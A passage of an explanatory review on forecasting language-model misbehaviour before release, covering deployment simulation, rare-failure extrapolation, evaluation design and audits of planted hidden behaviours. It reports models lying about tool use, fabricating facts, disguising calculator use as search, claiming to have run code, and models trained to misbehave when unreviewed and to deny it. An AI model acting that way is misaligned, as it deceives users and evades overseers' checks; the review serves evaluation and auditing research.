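The pharmacy could do the same before replacing its model, by having the new model answer 10,000 messages that customers sent to the old one.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the behaviours concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool.

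The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set of these on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before it first looked at the outcomes.

The sample excludes temporary chats, employee traffic, conversations with attached files, and conversations from users who withhold their data from model improvement. It also excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A pharmacy's customer service would normally run through the API, so the study did not check forecasts for services like that.

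### Accuracy compared with simpler forecasts

The team compared the simulation with two methods that need fewer resources. One predicts that each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts exist for nine of the 20 behaviours. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

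| Behaviour | Simulation | Hard prompts | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | – | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | – | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | – | 11.0 | 35.2 |

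Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. But the real rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times the forecast.

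Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who ignored the new model would also get a high correlation, because some behaviours are about 100 times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

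For the formal comparison, the team scored each forecast p against the real rate k using

score = −[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)],

which is lowest when p equals k. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66). The simulation lost most ground on fabricated facts, followed by calculator hacking, and gained most on lying about tools. An earlier version of the analysis had favoured the simulation, partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

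The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change forecast on eight of them. That comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows in advance which cases those will be. But those are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

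The team also checked whether each method predicted the direction of change. The nine behaviours with hard prompts give 27 comparisons over the three releases. In the 13 comparisons where the change was at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 12 times and the hard prompts seven times. In the other 14, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, both close to chance.

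The hard prompts gave six wrong predictions in the first group, three of them about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, which the team counted as a wrong prediction. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven. The remaining difference comes from one behaviour, violent wrongdoing, in two releases. The evidence favours the simulation but rests on few cases.

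Deployment simulation can also support predictions that a behaviour will not appear. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test indicated that the team's automated search would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted no new kind of misalignment more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and a search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. This result depends on the search detecting any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and calculator hacking is the only real case that supports that assumption.

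All these rates depend on the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which is itself an OpenAI model. If it misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because OpenAI ran all of it on private data. For misaligned conduct, the grader read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, which helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

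### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because people's messages have changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 reply to messages from its own real conversations. Call the resulting rate the rerun rate. Then

forecast/real rate = (forecast/rerun rate) × (rerun rate/real rate).

The first ratio measures the effect of using older messages, and the second that of the artificial set-up. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the rerun rate is 20 and the real rate is 60. Using older messages then made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the set-up made it too low by a further factor of 3. The two errors can also partly cancel if they run in opposite directions.

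The simulation set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this.

The small effect of older messages is encouraging, but it was measured in one product over a few months. A new tool or a new group of users could change the messages much more. Even under a single model, the rate of a behaviour often varied more between weeks than between releases. Recent messages may therefore give better forecasts. However, OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

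Tools are difficult to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model more material, such as a copy of the original code and records of past tool calls, the figure rose to 49.5%, about chance. The simulated sessions were realistic, but the team did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts for this setting against later use.

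Test recognition probably contributed little to the forecast errors, because it differed little between simulated and real conversations. The team asked GPT-5.2, in a fresh session, whether finished conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. The model's reasoning mentioned oversight or grading in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and between 0.8% and 76% of the traditional tests. These figures don't measure how recognition affects behaviour.

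### Evidence about inputs outside the sample

Deployment simulation works mainly by widening the sample. A random selection of 200,000 real conversations will include nearly every common kind of input, so the forecaster can assume much less about how behaviour on sampled inputs relates to behaviour on other inputs. The method's success does not show that an ordinary evaluation predicts behaviour on inputs it never sampled. The hard prompts and an experiment with old public conversations are more relevant to that question, because their inputs differ systematically from current use.

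OpenAI itself warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average traffic. To turn them into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour,

ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on hard prompts) + β,

using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then inserted GPT-5.4's test result. Each line rests on only three models. Even so, seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about 2.1 of the real rate.

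The other two forecasts, for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, were far too low. In both cases GPT-5.4 had failed none of the hard prompts. A test without failures is compatible with a range of rates, but the line gave a forecast close to zero. The simulation scored better than the hard prompts on six of the nine behaviours (p-value 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

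An unrepresentative test can still usefully predict how often a behaviour will occur after release if the developer knows from earlier models how test scores relate to rates in real use. A developer with no record of real use could not have estimated that relationship.

The old conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to share them in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of the three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

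In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65. When they ranked the models separately for each behaviour, the WildChat and real-use rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. WildChat also showed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although the original conversations took place long before that model existed.

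For six behaviours closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting whether a task is complete, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large on average as for the other behaviours. A few extreme errors must account for much of this difference, because 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of about 11. We would expect predictions to be worse for these behaviours, since WildChat contains little work with tools and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

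Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although the inputs were very different. This may be because a general tendency to behave well carries over between them. Alternatively, common faults, such as making things up, may largely determine both scores, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias.

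### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request sent 1,000 times might produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. The *elicitation probability* of an input is the probability that a single reply to it shows a given behaviour, here 0.1%. A test that collects one reply per input would probably record a refusal and miss the risk.

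Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one input in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 inputs gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), and the aim is to forecast Q(100,000), roughly the highest value among 100,000 inputs. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share S of inputs that score above s follows

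ln S = a × s + b,

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for s gives

s = −(ln n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in n raises the score by the same amount. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. The highest of many random draws often follows one of three distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high score s is approximately e^(−(s − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of this share is therefore approximately linear in s. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here but do not prove it.

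Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Raising s by a fixed amount multiplies −ln p by a fixed factor, so the magnitude should fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of inputs | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
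| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

In the test, the riskiest input produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies. The riskiest of 100,000 inputs is forecast to produce it about once in 60 replies.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that Claude models would reply with a particular harmful sentence, then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. When the forecasts used 1,000 requests, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

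Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude, than fitting a line to the highest ones. The bell curve also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply with useful instructions, the line's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the test requests and the later requests came from the same pool. The method forecasts what happens with more inputs of the same kinds, and Jones and colleagues state that they did not study what happens when the kinds of input change. The pharmacy could use 1,000 English messages to estimate the worst case among 100,000 English messages, but could not use them to estimate it among messages in Polish.

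### When the test misses the riskiest inputs

A forecast can fail even when the test and deployment inputs come from the same pool, if the riskiest kind is rare. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test with 44 prompts would include no such attack about 87% of the time, while a deployment with 891 prompts would include at least one about 94% of the time. When the test misses these attacks, a line fitted to its scores reflects only the milder prompts, and the forecast is too low.

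Forecasts can also be too low on real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat messages labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models they tested.

The forecasts were even less accurate when the kinds of input changed. When the researchers tested only the mildest family of password prompts and forecast results for the others, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two input distributions can be extremely similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Training the model to have more predictable high scores reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, even with the change in prompts, but that training still required sampling the deployment prompts.

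In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured elicitation probabilities using 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling needs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Phi-4's elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%.

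Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both sets. The experiment so far supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for requests on new subjects.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare risks without access to a model's internal workings. The method generates artificial prompts at random, then repeatedly keeps those that produce the most extreme replies and searches for similar prompts. If it keeps the top 10% in each of three rounds, and 30% of the final prompts produce the behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%. The researchers applied the method to excessively long replies from models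 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially with the way they generated the prompts, so they recommend using the figures to compare models under identical conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

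## Experiments that would test the relationship

Deployment simulation makes good forecasts largely because its sample leaves out so little. Researchers could test whether an evaluation predicts behaviour in regions of the input space it leaves out by deliberately withholding some regions and measuring the model's behaviour there afterwards. Most experiments so far have changed one factor at a time, such as the kind of input, the wording or the grading. Varying all three in one experiment would show which of them makes a forecast go wrong.

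### Hiding regions from the people who write the test

Suppose several pharmacy chains join forces to run such an experiment on 25 models.

1. Organisers who will not write the test list the input regions, using features such as language, type of medicine and available tools. One region might be Polish messages about eye drops.
2. They pick ten regions at random and hide them from the team that writes the evaluation. The team writes questions for the other regions and tests the models on them.
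3. The organisers name the hidden regions but show no questions from them. The team predicts each model's accuracy there, the order of the models, and which failures will stay below a stated rate.
4. The organisers publish the predictions, then test the models on the hidden regions.
5. They compare the team's errors with those of a simple forecast, such as "the same accuracy as in the familiar regions".

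Picking the hidden regions at random stops the organisers from choosing ones that suit their expectations. But it also makes the hidden regions resemble the familiar ones on average, which makes forecasting easier than it is in practice. Evaluators tend to leave out inputs that are awkward to write or grade, such as photographs, so the organisers should add some regions that earlier evaluations neglected and report the results for them separately. Developers should also be free to improve their models with the familiar questions first, as they normally would, because this can raise scores on the familiar regions without raising them on the hidden ones.

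### Crossing region, register and grading

Each question starts from a situation, such as an adult who took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon and two more at two o'clock. A model turns these facts into a test question. Separately, a person sees a photograph of the packet and a short account of the day, and types the message they would send to a pharmacy. The organisers don't show this person the test question, because the person would probably repeat its wording.

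One grader then rates how helpful each answer seems, and a pharmacist who has not seen the rating checks the advice against the leaflet and the facts of the situation. If the message left out a necessary fact, a reply that asks for it counts as correct. In a smaller sample, the person continues the conversation to the end, since participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use good suggestions.

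Each model gets eight scores, one for each combination of region (familiar or hidden), register (model-written questions or people's own messages) and grade (ratings or outcomes). A typical benchmark with a model as grader provides only the ratings for model-written questions in familiar regions. The pharmacy cares most about outcomes for people's own messages in hidden regions. The other six scores help locate where the benchmark stops being predictive.

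| Where the benchmark score stops predicting | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Models differ mainly in general quality | Keep the benchmark |
| In hidden regions, whatever the register and grade | Too few kinds of input | Cover more regions |
| On people's own messages, in every region | Wording or missing facts | Collect real messages |
| On outcomes but not on ratings | Graders reward appearances | Check answers against facts |
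| Only on people's own messages in hidden regions | Region and register interact | Test the two together |

Changing only the region or only the register would not reveal the last pattern. A model might ask for the tablet strength when a customer omits it, and give the right dose of eye drops when a question states everything, but still fail to ask for missing details in a message about eye drops.

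If the models kept nearly the same order and their accuracy fell within the predicted ranges, including in the neglected regions, the result would justify relying on ordinary benchmarks. If the order held but every model's accuracy dropped by 15 points, the benchmark would be useful for choosing between models but a poor basis for certifying one. Neither result would be strong evidence about rare failures, since even 400 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.75%.

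### Making the regions comparable

A model may do worse in a hidden region because the questions there are harder. Patel and colleagues cite an industrial benchmark on which the pass rate fell from 84.1% for bearings to 42.7% for motors, with the same question format. A prediction of the motor pass rate based on the bearing pass rate would be wrong whatever caused the drop. But if motor questions are harder for everyone, the drop does not show that models have trouble with unfamiliar equipment.

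One remedy is to choose questions that make similar demands in each region. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating those demands, though the organisers might need to add one for noticing missing facts.

For register, and for some regions such as languages, the organisers can use the same task in both versions, which also makes the comparison more precise. If a model scores 80% on each of two separate sets of 400 questions, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If both sets contain the same 400 tasks and the result changes on 10% of them, equally often in each direction, the standard error is √0.1/√400, or about 1.6 points.

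But rewording can remove a fact and change the correct reply, so two pharmacists should work out the correct reply from each version without seeing the other. They should keep some unclear messages, because the experiment is partly about them. If they agree that a fact is missing, they can record "ask for it" as the correct reply.

A human baseline is another way to check whether questions in the hidden regions are harder. Suppose pharmacists' scores fall from 96% in familiar regions to 90% in hidden ones, while a model's fall from 92% to 76%. About 6 of the model's 16 lost points may reflect harder questions. This correction is rough, because what is hard for a pharmacist may be easy for a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, calls for evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and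 how their test differed from the model's.

### How many questions and how many models

The standard error of a model's measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is its accuracy and n is the number of independent questions. At 80% accuracy on 400 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the 400 questions cover ten hidden regions equally, each region has only 40, and the standard error for a region with 80% accuracy is 6.3 points. The 400 questions are enough to estimate average accuracy across the hidden regions, but not to distinguish a region with 80% accuracy from one with 70%.

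The calculation is too optimistic if questions are near-copies of each other. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance, many questions came from the same rule, and a model usually got nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all wrong. Thousands of questions therefore carried about as much information as 130 independent ones.

To test whether rankings carry over, the number of models matters too. Statisticians compare correlations after converting each one to

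z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which gives 1.47 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for 0.7. The number of models needed to tell them apart, using a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/(1.47 − 0.87)]² ≈ 25.

Smaller studies are often inconclusive. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) calculates that 15 models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none.

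The 25 models must also be independent, but models from one family often share mistakes because they share training data and methods. A rough formula for the effective number in a group of k is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used it to show that nine model graders, with ρ = 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If the 25 models came from five families of five, with ρ = 0.5 within each family, they would be equivalent to only about eight independent models. An observed correlation of 0.9 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for 25 independent models. The formula was designed for averages, so this is only a guide. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST recommends handling dependent data more carefully, by modeling the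 sources of variation separately and choosing the sample size by simulation.

Noise in the scores weakens correlations further. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that comes from real differences. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 400 questions and a standard error of 2 points, reliability is 4²/(4² + 2²) = 0.8. With 150 questions it is about 0.6. The correlation that researchers observe is approximately

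true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

A true correlation of 0.9 would therefore appear as 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.62, and a true correlation of 0.7 as about 0.48. Distinguishing the two would take nearly 200 models. The organisers could correct the observed figure by dividing it by √0.48, but this would also magnify its margin of error. With 25 models, the corrected interval would run from about 0.4 to above 1, which is too wide to be useful. With 1,600 questions in each region group, both reliabilities would be about 0.94, and 41 independent models would be enough to distinguish the two correlations.

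### Three tests for agent rankings

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues specify tests of whether rankings of agents carry over, using an industrial maintenance benchmark with six subsets.

- *Held-out scenarios.* Split the benchmark at random, rank the agents on one part and check the order on the other.
- *Cross-subset transfer.* Rank the agents on five subsets, such as chillers and compressors, and check the order on the sixth. Repeat this for each subset.
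- *Rewording.* Paraphrase the request, rename the equipment, restate the dates or add irrelevant details, and check the order again.

If the ranking stays the same in the held-out test, that shows little, because both parts contain the same kinds of scenario. Cross-subset transfer comes closest to the hidden regions in the crossed design. The rewording test only partly addresses register, because the researchers would make the changes themselves instead of collecting operators' messages.

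Patel and colleagues argue that average scores are a poor basis for ranking agents. They prefer a score that subtracts penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results. They list four conditions the evidence should meet, some of which are easy to meet by chance, and promise to publish their position as refuted if the evidence does not meet them.

| Condition | How it could be met too easily |
|---|---|
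| The rank correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests | With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.69 |
| The top three agents drop out of the top five in at least 10% of splits | Agents that are nearly equal swap places by luck |
| The correlation between average score and instability is above 0.2 | With 25 unrelated pairs of values, this happens about 17% of the time |
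| The top tens under the old and new scores have an overlap below 0.85 | Replacing a single agent gives an overlap of 9/11 ≈ 0.82 |

The overlap in the last row is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Fixing thresholds in advance is still a strength because it limits how far researchers can reinterpret a disappointing result. Correcting the correlations for noise would make the first threshold much more informative.

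Patel and colleagues have not yet run the full study. They plan to run a pilot first, and would weaken their main claim if the held-out correlation in the pilot exceeded 0.95 for all three agent designs. They count the near-zero correlation in the CODS 2025 competition as partial support, though it came from only 13 entries. They also acknowledge that all their tests use a single benchmark, so a ranking could pass every test and still fail to predict how often operators override an agent's advice.

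### Asking developers to predict results they cannot look up

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay by Alan Chan for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes prediction evaluations, which test how well someone can predict a model's behaviour. In the main example, a developer asks a regulator to approve a model and submits its test results. The regulator builds further tests of the same category of task, with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer. In a monitored environment where it cannot run these tests, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. The regulator then runs the tests. If the predictions are poor, the regulator might require more testing or closer monitoring, or refuse approval for now.

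Chan suggests comparing developers' predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. This is a better standard than Chan's other suggestion, which treats accuracy near 50% on these yes-or-no predictions as evidence of poor understanding. When a model succeeds at 90% of tasks, a developer who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time.

Existing forecasts suggest how high that standard might be. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, had GPT-5 predict GPT-4's and GPT-4o's benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. Its predictions were off by about 15 points on average, while always guessing the mean score was off by 21 to 23. It was better at predicting which of two subsets of a benchmark would be harder. A developer that has tested its own model should be able to beat a forecaster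 that has read only a description.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) came closer to running a prediction evaluation. They measured 12 model set-ups on nine behavioural evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They fixed their claims and methods before scoring predictions on a reserved part of each evaluation. The table shows how well several methods predicted where a given model would show a behaviour more or less often.

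| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given a description | 0.04 |
| The model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| The model's own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| An outside model's forecast from the target's record | 0.30 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The second row is discouraging for evaluators who write scenarios from a description and expect the results to carry over. But these correlations compare situations within one model, so they don't show whether the scenarios would rank several models correctly. The last row gives a demanding baseline, the average of other models. If a developer can't beat it, its forecasts may reflect knowledge of AI systems in general. The baseline was strongest where models behave alike. It failed on one evaluation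 of whether agents follow policies (−0.09), where knowledge of the particular model would be more valuable.

Chan notes that a regulator may want to penalize forecasts more heavily when they make a model look too safe, but that this would encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. Chan suggests also judging the developers' reasoning. The regulator could also ask for probabilities and score them with a rule that rewards honesty, like the one OpenAI used for its release forecasts. It could then apply extra caution when deciding on the licence.

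Chan also raises the objection that developers could skip the predictions and run more tests. If the only aim is to find faults, this may well be the better use of money. Predictions, however, show whether the developer can anticipate results beyond its tests. Even accurate predictions don't show that the test scores helped, because a developer might forecast well from its knowledge of the training data. An experiment could isolate the effect of the scores by giving them to a random half of the forecasters and checking whether that half predicts results in the hidden regions better than the other half.

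### Planting a fault and seeing who finds it

When evaluators find no fault in a model, nobody can tell whether they missed one. To measure how often this happens, researchers can train a model to misbehave only on inputs from a region they choose, then give it to evaluators who do not know the region. Because the researchers know the fault exists, they can count how often evaluators miss it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One model, for example, failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Five control models behaved well under every system prompt. The researchers tried ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model with each technique. The models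 trained to misbehave showed the behaviour at rates indistinguishable from those of the controls.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. Some behaviours appeared in most conversations and others only in narrow circumstances. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

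| Models and tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| All models, ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| All models, best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second model write many varied texts for the target model to continue. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The investigator rarely detected a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because it had little reason to claim to be one of those researchers.

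How much a clean report lowers the probability of a fault depends on detection rates like these. Suppose evaluators find 58% of planted faults and wrongly report a fault in 10% of normal models. A clean report then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.42/0.90 ≈ 0.47, which lowers a 20% probability to about 10%. If they find only 22% of planted faults, the probability falls to about 18%. The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption, since every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the study could not measure false alarms. The investigator also knew there was something to find, unlike real auditors.

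Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with narrow extra training. An investigator that could compare each model's internal activity before and after this training identified the training's broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that used only prompts. Mixing the special training data with an equal amount of ordinary text mostly removed the traces in internal activity. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) planted the same harmless habits using seven training methods and matched how often the habits appeared. The habits were often hardest to detect from internal activity after more realistic training. A detection rate therefore depends partly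 on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

The bias can also run the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training can damage a model in ways that hide the planted behaviour. One model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reasons when an investigator asked for them. Across 19 models with planted behaviours, one method of reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted behaviour shows it when it should and not otherwise, keeps its general abilities, and still writes naturally.

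Most of this evidence concerns tools that look inside a model, so it is less informative about ordinary tests that use only inputs and outputs. Those tests can also miss natural behaviour. Kane and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their test prompts did not trigger this, though another team had used a large automated search to find prompts that did.

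Kane and colleagues tested whether a model had a habit of making false claims about running code, without using the input that triggers it. They trained a small part of the model on examples of such claims and measured how readily it learned to make them. When only 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found. The method is a promising way to learn about inputs that evaluations never sampled, but the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour. The model may also have learned the two comparison behaviours more slowly because its earlier safety training opposed them more strongly. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

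### The regions that remain

Once the organisers have measured a hidden region, it is no longer unsampled. Even if the predictions were accurate there, extending the result to a region nobody has measured requires another assumption about how the two regions are related.

Choosing the hidden regions at random would close part of this gap. If the organisers drew ten from a much longer list and the predictions held in all ten, they could be 95% confident that the predictions would hold in at least 74% of the regions on the list (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Raising that to 95% of regions would require 59 hidden regions without a failure. Adding questions to the original ten would make each result more precise but would hardly change this limit, which depends mainly on the number of regions sampled.

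The experiment can also support a more specific claim about how regions relate, such as that accuracy falls by about 5 points when the language changes and by 15 when a message omits a fact. Other researchers can test that claim on new regions, and each success gives them more reason to rely on it in the next region. A single clear failure would show that it does not hold everywhere. But the claim covers only the kinds of difference that the organisers thought to vary. If the pharmacy began to accept voice messages, it would still have to test the model on some of them.
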